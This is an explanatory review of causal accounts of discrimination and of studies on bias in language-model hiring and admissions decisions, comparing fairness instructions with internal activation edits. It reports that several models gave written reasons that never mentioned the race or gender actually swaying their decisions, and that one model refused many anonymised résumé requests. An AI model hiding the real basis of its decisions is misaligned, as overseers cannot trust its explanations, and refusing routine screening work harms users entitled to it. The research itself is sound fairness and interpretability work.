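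Wasow and Sen say that studying an element of race partly solves the problem that nobody can manipulate race itself. The element must be changeable, relevant to the research question and closely tied to race. Surnames are one example. In the figures Wasow and Sen use, about 90 percent of people called Washington are Black and 98 percent of people called Yoder are White. The approach also helps with timing, because people can acquire or change many elements long after birth.

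Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow don't explain how the elements of race relate to the whole, or what qualifies something as an element. Calling a name a part of race doesn't explain why experimenters replace Emily with Lakisha and not with another typically White name. They choose Lakisha because it changes what the employer believes about the applicant's race, which makes the name a proxy for race rather than a part of it. A name's close tie to race also doesn't explain why it would belong in the bundle, because a researcher needs some other way to say who is Black before learning that 90 percent of Washingtons are Black.

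The effects of the elements also may not add up to an effect of race. An employer might overlook an unusual name or an unfamiliar neighbourhood on its own, but react strongly to the two together.

Kusner and colleagues similarly regard an audit study of names as an intervention on one aspect of race, which is a complex social construct. This is a reasonable description of the experiment, but it doesn't fully support their own criterion, counterfactual fairness, which concerns a change in the person's whole race.

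### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues think that none of these replies solves the problem, because each replaces race with something associated with it. They trace the problem to an assumption made by both defenders and critics of causal models, that every relevant variable has to go into one model at one level of detail. If race, names and schooling all appear in the same model, modularity requires that it be possible to change race without changing names or schooling. That makes little sense if names and schooling are part of what race is.

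Their solution uses causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, one can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Nobody would treat crimson and red as rival causes, or ask what the bird would do if the object stayed crimson but stopped being red.

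The detailed model has a variable for the exact shade and another for whether the bird pecks. In the simpler model, the only colours are red and blue. An alignment map, written τ, connects the models:

τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red

τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

A map alone proves very little, since one can draw a map between any two models. The simpler model counts as an abstraction only if the map is causally consistent, which means that these two procedures always give the same result:

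1. Intervene, then simplify. Change the object from crimson to cyan in the detailed model. The bird stops pecking. Translate this with τ, and the result is "blue, no pecking".
2. Simplify, then intervene. Translate crimson into red and cyan into blue. Change the object from red to blue in the simpler model. The result is again "blue, no pecking".

A bird that pecked only at crimson objects would break the rule. Changing an object from crimson to scarlet would stop the pecking, but the object would be red before and after in the simpler model, so nothing in that model would explain why the pecking stopped.

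Mossé and colleagues treat race as they treat red. The detailed model describes a person's name, schooling, family and other attributes and social relations. The map says which combinations of these amount to being Black or White. Race causes an outcome if changing race, by changing some of the details that make it up, changes the outcome. When Bertrand and Mullainathan altered only the names, they were in effect testing whether

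P(callback | do(race = Black)) ≠ P(callback | do(race = White))

for applicants with the same qualifications, where choosing a name is the way to carry out each intervention on race. The gap they found in callbacks is evidence that the two probabilities differ.

Modularity now has to hold only within each model. An experimenter can change the name without changing the school in the detailed model, and race can change without changing qualifications in the simpler one. Changing race always means changing at least one of its parts, but Mossé and colleagues regard this as harmless, just as it is harmless that turning a red object blue changes its shade.

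Weinberger holds that the applicant remains Black when her name changes, whereas Mossé and colleagues treat changing the name as the way the experimenter changes race in the model. Their view is easier to accept for invented applicants, who consist of little more than a page of text, than for a real person, who wouldn't become White by changing her name. Applying the model to a real person would require a map that includes much more.

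### Which changes count as a change of race?

How much the reply achieves depends on the map. Here are invented callback rates, in percent, for two employers who each receive four kinds of résumé:

| Name | High school | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | Mostly White | 10 | 12 |
| Emily | Mostly Black | 10 | 4 |
| Lakisha | Mostly White | 6 | 12 |
| Lakisha | Mostly Black | 6 | 4 |

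Employer A reacts only to the name and Employer B only to the school. Suppose that, in the map, the name determines an applicant's race and school is a separate qualification. An applicant whose race is changed from White to Black then loses four points with Employer A and none with Employer B. If school determines race instead and the name is separate, the same change has no effect with Employer A, but the applicant loses eight points with Employer B.

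Both maps are causally consistent, so we can't use the callback rates to choose between them. To judge an employer, someone has to decide whether attending a mostly Black school is part of being Black or a fact about education that the employer may fairly consider.

Consistency can also fail. Suppose an applicant counts as Black if either the name or the school suggests it. Three of the four résumés are then from Black applicants, and Employer A's callback rates for them are 10, 6 and 6 percent. The effect of changing an applicant's race to Black therefore depends on whether the name, the school or both change.

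Perfect consistency is a strict requirement, and Mossé and colleagues allow approximate versions. The simplest requires almost all of the different ways of making a change to have effects very close to their average. Employer A fails this version too, since the average of 10, 6 and 6 is about 7.3. In a real audit study, a researcher would want to know whether nearly every typically Black name received a similar response. If a few names accounted for most of the gap, the researcher would have reason to doubt that employers were reacting to race in general.

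Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing a map involves moral judgement. They think the advantage of their model is that researchers have to state this judgement openly, so that others can challenge it. In 2024, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly asked researchers for an explicit theory of what race is and an explicit view of fair treatment. The two groups still disagree, partly about whether a causal model is a good place to express that theory and view.

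Critics also argue that audits and similar tests measure the wrong quantity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object, for instance, to imagining a university where as many women as men apply to maths. Mossé and colleagues reply that this is a reason to reject a particular causal model, not causal models in general. Critics can express their objection by proposing a different model. For example, someone who would compare Jamal with a Greg who has higher grades can use a model in which grades change along with race.

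The reply is convincing where the dispute is about what to vary. It does less to defend Pearl's analysis of Berkeley admissions, which separates the effect of sex through choice of department from its direct effect on admission. If a woman's choice of department is part of what makes up her sex, it belongs below sex in the map, not in the diagram as a separate variable. Sex can still be a cause of rejection, but the diagram no longer has two paths to compare.

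Others argue that discrimination calls for constitutive rather than causal explanation. Mossé and colleagues associate this view with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a 2020 article by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, and more broadly Hu's later work. Weinberger describes an example from the 2020 article in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The man's sex seems to have made the difference if he is compared with a woman married to a man, who would have kept her job, but not if he is compared with a woman married to a woman, who would also have been fired. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex, and why the law protects people on grounds of sex.

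Mossé and colleagues reply that the appeal to constitutive explanation is best understood as distinguishing two kinds of causal discrimination, and that causal models can represent both. The society of Royals shows how a causal model might capture such a difference. Two people step off the pavement for someone in a purple cape, one because purple cloth frightens him and the other because she defers to Royals. Only she would also make way for a Royal recognised by some other sign. An experimenter could discover this by varying the signs.

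This would show what each person was responding to, but it wouldn't explain how wearing a cape came to signify rank, or why deferring to rank is unjust. Kohler-Hausmann thinks those questions matter most. Mossé and colleagues can reply that a causal claim doesn't have to answer every question about discrimination. They also warn against giving up the causal idea, because audit studies, American law and many people's accounts of their own treatment depend on it.

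### Counterfactuals that leave race alone

Researchers can use a causal model to reason about fairness without imagining a change of race. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) ask what could have given a person a different outcome while the person's race stayed the same. Loftus had earlier helped devise counterfactual fairness, which does rely on imagining such a change.

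The method uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave every equation as it is and change the background conditions that feed into the equations. An intervention, by contrast, replaces an equation. If a lamp is off, intervening means imagining that someone forced it on regardless of the switch, while backtracking means imagining that someone had pressed the switch earlier and the wiring worked as usual. Because no equation changes, the method doesn't need modularity.

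Many background conditions could lead to the same outcome, so the researcher has to say which alternatives to consider and how much to weight each. Bynum and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions into those a person could change and those they could not. Race goes in the second group and stays at its actual value.

In their main example, an employer offers a job to everyone in the majority group, and to anyone else whose qualification score X is above zero:

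offer = (majority group) or (X > 0)

The scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half of all people score above zero. Now consider the imagined cases in which a person gets an offer. For someone in the minority group, X is above zero in all of them. For someone in the majority, it is above zero in only half. Bynum and colleagues call this a difference in opportunity, and their criterion for groups rules it out:

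P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′)

S is whatever they count as a person's opportunity, here the qualification score. Ŷ is the decision, G is the group, and the asterisks mark imagined values. Under the equation, the routes to each decision should be the same for every group. They also measure effort. A minority applicant with a score of −1 would need to gain more than one point to get an offer, while a majority applicant with the same score already has an offer.

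This avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to interventions, but someone still has to judge which equations are right and what a person could change. Bynum and colleagues themselves ask whether a qualification score measures only what is morally relevant or also reflects access to resources. If the minority applicants went to worse schools, offering jobs to everyone with a score above zero might be unfair, even though both groups would need the same score.

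The method can show that an applicant had fewer ways to get the job than people in another group. But it doesn't establish that she would have got the job if her race had been different, which is the claim the other replies were meant to preserve. A court applying the but-for test would still have to decide that question.

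## Hiring and admissions tests of internal edits against written instructions

An auditor of human employers can change only what the employer reads, but an engineer can also change the numbers a language model computes from what it reads. Telling the model to be fair would be much easier, though, since anyone can write an instruction without access to the model's weights. There was also some evidence that instructions work. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues gave a model short decision scenarios on topics such as jobs and credit, and found that adding a sentence stressing the importance of avoiding discrimination reduced bias.

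Two studies from 2025 compared written instructions with internal edits on hiring or admissions decisions. Both found instructions unreliable. Their results differed on whether an edit developed in one setting still works in another.

### When telling a model to be fair backfires

Nguyen and Tan (2025) invented two tasks for *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. In the admissions task, the model reads an applicant's name, grade average, number of student clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and answers yes or no on whether to admit the applicant to one of 20 universities. In the hiring task, it reads a name, years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals, and answers yes or no on whether to hire the applicant for one of 40 jobs. Only the name indicates race, and it comes from one of four lists of 100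 names, one each for Asian, Black, Latino and White people.

They tested two small models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, and measured bias by giving each profile to the model with names from all four groups:

BiasScore = 100 × average over profiles of σ(decisions for the four races)

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. σ is 0 if all four versions of a profile get the same answer and 0.5 if two get a yes and two get a no, so the highest possible score is 50. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, so the name changed the answer for roughly three profiles in ten. It accepted 62 percent of applicants with White names, 58 percent with Asian names, 52 percent with Latino names and 50 percent with Black names. LLaMA scored 26.79 on hiring, accepting 83 percent of applicants with Asian names and 50 percent of those with White names.

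Nguyen and Tan then added fairness instructions to the prompt. "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised Gemma's admissions score to 19.60, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.07. In hiring, both instructions raised the score from 8.55 to over 20. Other wordings made the model useless. With a prompt opposing affirmative action, Gemma turned down every applicant in both tasks. LLaMA tended to do the opposite, accepting about 99 percent of applicants when told not to discriminate.

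A model that gives everyone the same answer has a BiasScore of zero, so the score means little without the acceptance rate. These models' decisions were also sensitive to the prompt's wording, even when it didn't mention fairness. Nguyen and Tan had to adjust the wording for each model to find a prompt that produced a racial gap without making the model accept or reject everyone. Their results are good reason to distrust instructions given to models this small, but larger models usually follow instructions better.

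### Searching for the part of an activation that carries race

To find where Gemma represents race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search. The method applies causal abstraction, which Mossé and colleagues use to describe race in society, to the inside of a network. The network is the detailed model. The simpler model has a variable for the race that a name suggests, and the search looks for a subspace of the activations that behaves like this variable. It works on pairs of applicants:

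1. Take two applicants. Scott has a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters, and Gemma admits him to Harvard. Deandre has a grade average of 1.61, no clubs and one letter.
2. Change the name. Ask Gemma about an applicant called Deandre who has Scott's record. In this example the answer changes to no.
3. Change the activation instead. Run Gemma on Scott's original prompt, but at one layer replace the part of the activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of Deandre's activation.
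4. Compare the answers. If the subspace carries what the model infers from the name, and none of the grades or clubs, step 3 should also give a no.

In symbols, step 3 replaces Scott's activation with

H′ = P⊥H(Scott) + P H(Deandre)

where P keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. Suppose Scott's activation is (5, 2, 1), Deandre's is (3, 4, 7), and the subspace is just the second entry. The new activation is (5, 4, 1). A real subspace usually cuts across many entries, which is why the method has "distributed" in its name. The computer adjusts the subspace over about 2,000 pairs until steps 2 and 3 agree as often as possible.

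Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the model's output after an internal swap matches the causal model's prediction on new pairs of prompts. It reached 85 percent for Gemma in admissions and 84 percent in hiring. Both results came from the middle layers at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer. LLaMA's best result was about 74 percent. At many other layers and positions, accuracy was no better than chance.

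The subspace takes up 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA. The search selects for anything in a name that alters the decision, so a subspace this large may encode more than race.

### What the edit did, and where it failed

Nguyen and Tan tried two edits at the layer with the highest accuracy. One replaces the part of each activation inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races, so every applicant has the same value there. The other deletes that part. For comparison, they also averaged the whole activation and deleted a random subspace of 500 dimensions. The table gives Gemma's results in admissions.

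| Change | BiasScore | Applicants accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 19.6 | 30 |
| Instruction calling discrimination illegal | 23.1 | 42 |
| Instruction calling fairness "very important" | 5.5 | 4 |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.8 | 60 |
| Race subspace deleted | 2.6 | 63 |
| Whole activation averaged | 11.9 | 55 |
| Random subspace deleted | 0.0 | 0 |

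Averaging the race subspace reduced the score by 57.5 percent in admissions and by 37.9 percent in hiring, without making Gemma accept or reject everyone. In admissions, all four groups then had acceptance rates between 57.5 and 62.75 percent. The remaining score of 5.75 means the name still changed the answer for more than one profile in ten, but these changes favoured the same groups less consistently. Deleting the subspace was less dependable because it made Gemma reject everyone in hiring, although it worked best of all in admissions.

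With LLaMA, averaging reduced the admissions score by about a third and reversed the order of the groups, so that White names did best and Asian names worst. In hiring, it increased the score from 26.79 to 37.84, which shows that an internal edit can backfire as badly as an instruction. The acceptance rate for Asian names fell from 83 to 20 percent, while the rate for White names rose from 50 to 85 percent.

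Nguyen and Tan also tested whether a subspace found in one setting worked in another. Gemma's admissions subspace worked well in hiring, where it reduced the score from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the same edit cut the average acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. They call this format change seemingly innocuous, but the prompts also differed in content. The paragraph version included a 1 percent acceptance rate and an instruction to be very selective, while the list version included a 20 percent acceptance rate and an instruction to consider carefully. A subspace found with the list reduced bias in the paragraph version by about 40 percent.

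Stating the applicant's race changed which applicants Gemma favored. It accepted 71 percent of Latino applicants but only 19 percent of White applicants, who had done best when names were the only clue to race. Averaging the subspace found from names greatly reduced this bias, but averaging the whole activation worked almost as well, so the result is weak evidence that the model uses the same subspace for stated race. No subspace transferred usefully in LLaMA, and its admissions subspace made it offer every applicant a job.

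### Realistic details bring the bias back

Karvonen and Marks tested larger models on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs about fair hiring. They measured bias as the difference between groups in the percentage of candidates the model recommended interviewing.

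With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap was 2 points or less in each of the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include: the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to nearly 12. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps shrank when the models had to give reasons before answering, but grew again when the prompt said to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent.

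Where substantial gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, much as in Gao and colleagues' audit. Even under the one instruction of the four that prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews at a rate 10.8 points higher than White candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's description of itself might be prompting the models to favour some groups, because it mentions people from all backgrounds. When they removed everything about diversity from the description, the gaps stayed about the same size.

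The experiment shows that an employer can't rely on an instruction just because it passed a simple test. It doesn't measure how much larger the gaps would have been without an instruction, because every prompt included one.

### Reasons that leave out race

An employer may not be able to catch this bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a review by GPT-4o to search the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in settings where the decisions were clearly biased, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning, on the 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns flipped its decision. Its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender either.

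In one of these pairs, both candidates have the same engineering degree and about 20 years of IT experience in the military. The model described Tamika Williams's government experience as transferable and recommended an interview. It listed the same experience as a weakness for Todd Baker and recommended rejection. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, so a reader would need to see both to suspect that the name had made the difference.

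Later work suggests that models often, but not always, fail to mention such influences. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unmentioned influences and ran it on seven models with the same set of résumés. A language model proposed characteristics that might matter, rewrote each résumé with and without them, and checked whether the decision changed. They counted a bias as unmentioned if, in cases where the decision changed, no more than 30 percent of the explanations cited the characteristic.

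Five of the seven models had an unmentioned bias towards women, and five had one towards candidates with Black-sounding names. Arcuschin and colleagues consider the effects, about 3 to 5 points, consistent with the 6 to 12 points in the earlier study because asking for reasoning tends to reduce the gap. But Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographics. In one comparison, 67.5 percent of its explanations referred to a race-related characteristic, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. Grok sometimes mentioned a person's background only to call it irrelevant, so we can't tell from a mention whether race affected the decision.

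### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, the edit that moves every applicant to the midpoint between the two group averages. In symbols,

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the activation, u is the direction with its length set to 1, v · u is how far the activation extends along that direction, and b is the midpoint.

For example, suppose the activations have two entries and the race direction is the second, so u = (0, 1). If the two group averages are 1 and 3 along this direction, the midpoint is b = 2. An applicant whose activation is (4, 2.8) is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 0.8 from the second entry and gives (4, 2). For an applicant at (4, 1.3), the edit adds 0.7 and also gives (4, 2). The first entry, which might carry information about experience, doesn't change.

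They made this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word of the prompt. They divided each entry of a direction by how much that entry normally varies, then set the direction's length to 1, because the division reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. They found the directions using only Tamkin and colleagues' short synthetic scenarios and tested them on the real résumés, because Nguyen and Tan's subspaces had transferred poorly between prompts.

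The edited models still received the instructions against bias, so the results show the effect of adding the edit to an instruction. The table gives the average racial gap over the four instructions, in percentage points. A positive number means that the model favoured Black candidates. The last column gives the change in the model's percentage score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

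| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, edited | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The edit also worked with details about General Motors combined with the top 10 percent rule. Across all the settings, average gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Gaps under a single instruction can be larger. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B interviewed women at a rate 3.6 points higher than men before the edit and 5.4 points higher after it.

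A harder test used résumés with no names, where the only cue to race was a line mentioning a historically Black or a mostly White college. This line produced average gaps of up to 7.6 points in favour of candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit reduced the gaps to about 2 points or less, even though the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or region, but they argue that if an edit for race removes most of the gap, the models were probably inferring race. This argument is reasonable if the direction mainly represents race.

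Closing the gap sometimes changed the overall interview rate too. With simple prompts, the average rate changed by no more than 1.8 points. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B selected 48.3 percent of White candidates and 58.6 percent of Black candidates for interview before the edit, and about 67 percent of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a preference wouldn't normally raise both groups above the favoured group's original rate. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general. In Mistral, the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33 percent, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5 percent to the same level. An employer who used such an edit would have to check the overall interview rate as well as the gap.

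### Why one edit transferred better

Nguyen and Tan's edit could fail when the prompt changed, while Karvonen and Marks's directions worked on real résumés that looked nothing like the scenarios they came from. Neither study varied the possible reasons one at a time, so any explanation is conjecture. The studies differ in at least three respects:

- **The models.** Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B are much smaller than models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. A larger model may have a more general representation of race. It may also be more stable, since small changes to the prompt were enough to make the small models accept or reject everyone.
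- **The method.** A subspace of 500 dimensions, trained to reproduce decisions on one task, may include details of that task. Averaging it would then disturb those details when the task changes. A single direction leaves nearly all of the activation as it was, and subtracting averages doesn't depend on the model's decisions at all. On the other hand, Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every word, so their intervention was not smaller in every way.
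- **The data.** Nguyen and Tan filled in one template for each task. Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios cover many kinds of decision, so whatever is peculiar to one of them should mostly average out.

The tests of transfer also differed. Karvonen and Marks changed the company, the hiring standard and the signal of race, but they always asked for an interview decision about an IT worker. They did not repeat Nguyen and Tan's test of turning a paragraph into a list. Nguyen and Tan had the more complicated task of equalising four groups rather than two. An experiment that applied both methods to the same models and prompts would help separate these explanations.

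### Evidence from 2026

More recent work supports the finding that instructions are unreliable and suggests a simpler alternative to editing. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, résumés in a standard Japanese format with male or female names. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore name and gender reduced the difference by only 0.02 points, which could be chance, though they tried only one wording and another might have worked better. Deleting the name removed nearly all of the difference, but GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

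Deleting names works only if nothing else in the résumé reveals the candidate's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested how well models could guess ethnicity and gender from anonymised résumés. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly for several groups when the résumé listed the languages a candidate spoke, and could usually infer gender from the candidate's activities. Employers can't easily delete languages, because they may matter for the job. Based on the college test, an internal edit might help here, but it may not work for every such clue.

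Other results are less favourable to editing. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) studied models that recommend items such as films. Steering the five most gender-sensitive layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B reduced a measure of bias inside the models by a factor of three to eight, yet the recommendations became more biased. Instructions slightly reduced the bias in the recommendations, though some figures in this comparison were estimated rather than measured. Recommending films is a different task from choosing whom to interview, but the result is a reason not to judge an edit by its effect inside the model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) raises the concern that reducing one bias can make others worse. Karvonen and Marks measured only race and gender, so their results can't rule this out for age, disability or religion.

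The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a model's internal representations differ by group but its decisions do not. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three open-weight models the same 111 résumés. They found a direction for expertise by comparing activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with activations for statements from beginners. Adding this direction to Gemma-2 2B's activations raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. Applicants' average positions along the direction differed by race and gender, but the models' hiring rates did not differ significantly between these groups. An audit of decisions alone would therefore miss the internal differences. It is unknown whether these differences would affect decisions under another prompt, and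 Fuentes and Mueller did not test a way to remove them.

All the hiring experiments simplify the real process. Karvonen and Marks considered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, gave the models no detailed job descriptions, and asked for a single yes or no. A real employer might rank hundreds of people, interview some and then choose among them, and bias could enter at any stage.

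The edits also require access to the weights. Karvonen and Marks showed that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were biased, but they could edit only open-weight models. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that employers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot edit it either. The company that owns the model could make the edit for them, but none of these studies tests such an edit on a leading commercial model.

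It is also uncertain how much bias remains in the newest models. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs against a fixed list of criteria. Neither stating a candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin nor suggesting it with a name had a statistically significant effect on scores or ranks. But when the researchers ran the same CVs again, about 30 percent of GPT-6 Luna's typical top five candidates dropped out of the top five, as did 18 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Random variation of that size could hide a small bias. To find out whether an edit had reduced that bias, a researcher would have to run each CV many times, both with the edit and without it.

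## Whether bias can be removed while knowledge of groups is kept

Karvonen and Marks's edit gave every applicant the same value along the directions for race and gender. An employer loses little if a screening model can no longer tell these groups apart, but other users need a model that can. Someone translating "the nurse" into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine noun, and should choose the feminine if the nurse is called Marie. A doctor wants a model whose answers reflect that multiple sclerosis is more common in women. A moderator looking for racist posts needs a model that can detect when a post is about race.

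Whether an engineer can remove a stereotype from a model and keep its knowledge of groups depends on whether the two share a mechanism. Suppose one entry of an activation, g, is positive when the text suggests a woman, and later layers use it to choose a pronoun. The name Marie sets g to 2, and the word "nurse" sets it to 1 because of a stereotype. Setting g to zero removes the stereotype, but the model can no longer choose the right pronoun for Marie. If "nurse" instead acted through a separate entry, h, which names did not affect, setting h to zero would remove only the stereotype.

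### Labelling names and labelling jobs

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked for parts of Gemma-2-9B that behave like h. They gave the model lists of eight words and told it to label each one. Some lists contained first names, to be labeled by race or gender. Others contained professions, such as janitor, nurse and CEO, to be labeled by race, gender or level of education. A name is real evidence about a person's group, so Shan and Mueller counted correct labels for names as knowledge worth keeping. A profession is much weaker evidence, so they counted a lopsided pattern of race or gender labels as a stereotype. The instructions didn't let the model decline, so when labeling by race it had to call a janitor Black, White, Asian or Hispanic.

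Before any edit, Gemma gave the expected gender for 87.3 percent of names and the expected race for 94.9 percent. Professions have no correct race or gender, so Shan and Mueller measured how far the model's labels were from a reference distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖R) = sum over labels c of P(c) × log [ P(c) / R(c) ]

P(c) is how often the model gives label c, and R(c) is how often that label occurs in the reference. The reference is uniform (every label is equally common) for race and gender, and comes from American labour statistics for education.

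Suppose a model labels "nurse" as female or male many times, and we measure the KL divergence of its answers from an even split, using base-2 logarithms. If it always answers "female", the divergence is 1 × log(1/0.5) = 1. If it answers "female" three times in four, the divergence is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.19. An even split gives 0. From the first case to the second, stereotyped answers fall by a quarter but the divergence falls by about four fifths, so a percentage change in KL divergence is not the same as a percentage change in the answers.

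Shan and Mueller then set sparse autoencoder features to zero, up to 100 in each layer, and compared ways of choosing them. Attribution uses the same kind of estimate as SHIFT to pick the features whose removal would most change the probability of the model's answer. Correlation picks the features most reliably active when a particular label is present, whether or not they affect the output. They could choose features on one task and test the edit on another, for instance by removing the features that matter for labelling names while the model labelled professions.

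| Features removed | Name accuracy, before and after (%) | KL divergence for professions, before and after | Change in KL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, by attribution | 87.3, 88.0 | 0.686, 0.644 | −6.1 |
| Race of names, by attribution | 94.9, 92.9 | 0.910, 0.599 | −34.2 |
| Race of names, by correlation | 94.9, 95.2 | 0.910, 1.125 | +23.6 |
| Race of professions, by correlation | 94.9, 81.1 | 0.910, 1.011 | +11.1 |
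| Education, by attribution | | 1.692, 2.969 | +75.5 |
| Education, by correlation | | 1.692, 1.172 | −30.7 |

The first two rows are the main evidence that an edit can reduce stereotyping while largely preserving recognition. Removing gender features lowered gender bias by 6.1 percent without reducing name recognition, and removing race features lowered racial bias by 34.2 percent but also lowered name accuracy by 2.1 percent. In the fourth row, by contrast, the edit damaged recognition and the stereotypes got slightly worse. Shan and Mueller conclude that gender bias is fairly separate from the model's other abilities, while racial bias is closely tied to recognising race.

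The gender edit left most of the original skew in place. Nearly every profession kept exactly the same score, and only a few, such as cook and CEO, improved. The race edit had a larger effect, but an uneven one. Labels for engineers, developers and sheriffs became more balanced, while those for janitors and carpenters became less balanced. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, gender bias fell more than racial bias, by about 24 percent compared with less than 4 percent, although that model recognised the race of only 61.8 percent of names to begin with.

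It is also unclear what the removed features do. The most influential ones that Shan and Mueller describe respond to dates, numbers, computer code and technical writing, and none responds to race or gender as such. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with certain groups. But the task requires a rigidly formatted list, so some of these features may only help the model produce the list. Removing attribution features raised the perplexity of the output by about 30 percent on average, meaning the text was harder for a second model to predict, usually because of stray punctuation or spacing. The best race edit raised perplexity by only 3.4 percent, so broken formatting can't explain that edit's result.

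The results were worse when the model had to write the label before the word. Every edit to race features then lowered name accuracy and increased racial bias. If the stereotype had its own mechanism, one would expect some edit to work in both formats.

Results were better on Winogender, a more natural test in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of its 720 sentences, the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the job. Removing gender features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 percent, and accuracy on the full set rose slightly. The other ways of choosing features did almost as well, including one that had barely affected gender bias in the profession task, so the improvement doesn't show that attribution found the parts of the model responsible for the stereotype.

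### What an unbiased answer would look like

The education results show that an edit can remove information unrelated to bias. After Shan and Mueller removed the attribution features, Gemma answered "Bachelor" for almost every job. Its answers for teachers went from 75 percent bachelor's degrees and 25 percent master's to all bachelor's. Its answers for counsellors went from mostly master's degrees to 86 percent bachelor's and 14 percent high school. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse. A prior is the answer one would give before learning anything about the particular case, and the model gave the most common answer because it had lost the information it used to distinguish jobs.

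Removing the correlation features moved the answers closer to the labour statistics but made some of them worse. Gemma had always given lawyers a doctoral degree, which is reasonable because American lawyers normally hold a Juris Doctor. After the edit, it gave them a doctorate 43 percent of the time and a bachelor's 29 percent. It also gave 12 percent of teachers only a high school education. The KL score improves when a model's answers vary as much as real workers' qualifications do, but a person asked for one level of education per job would sensibly give the usual one each time. The 30.7 percent fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that the model became less biased.

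The equal-split reference is even harder to defend as a general standard for race and gender. A model scores zero only if it calls a quarter of sheriffs Asian and a quarter Hispanic, which doesn't match the American population or any likely workforce. An equal split might be a good target for a model that invents story characters, but it would be a poor one for a model that estimates how many nurses in a hospital need women's changing rooms.

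The problem is clear in medicine. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had the open-weight model OLMo-7B write short descriptions of imaginary patients with various diseases, and compared the results with American studies of real patients.

| Disease and group | Real patients (%) | Patients the model invented (%) |
|---|---|---|
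| Multiple sclerosis, women | 76 | 94 |
| Sarcoidosis, women | 64 | 98 |
| Sarcoidosis, Black | 38 | 69 |
| Hepatitis B, Asian | 21 | 74 |

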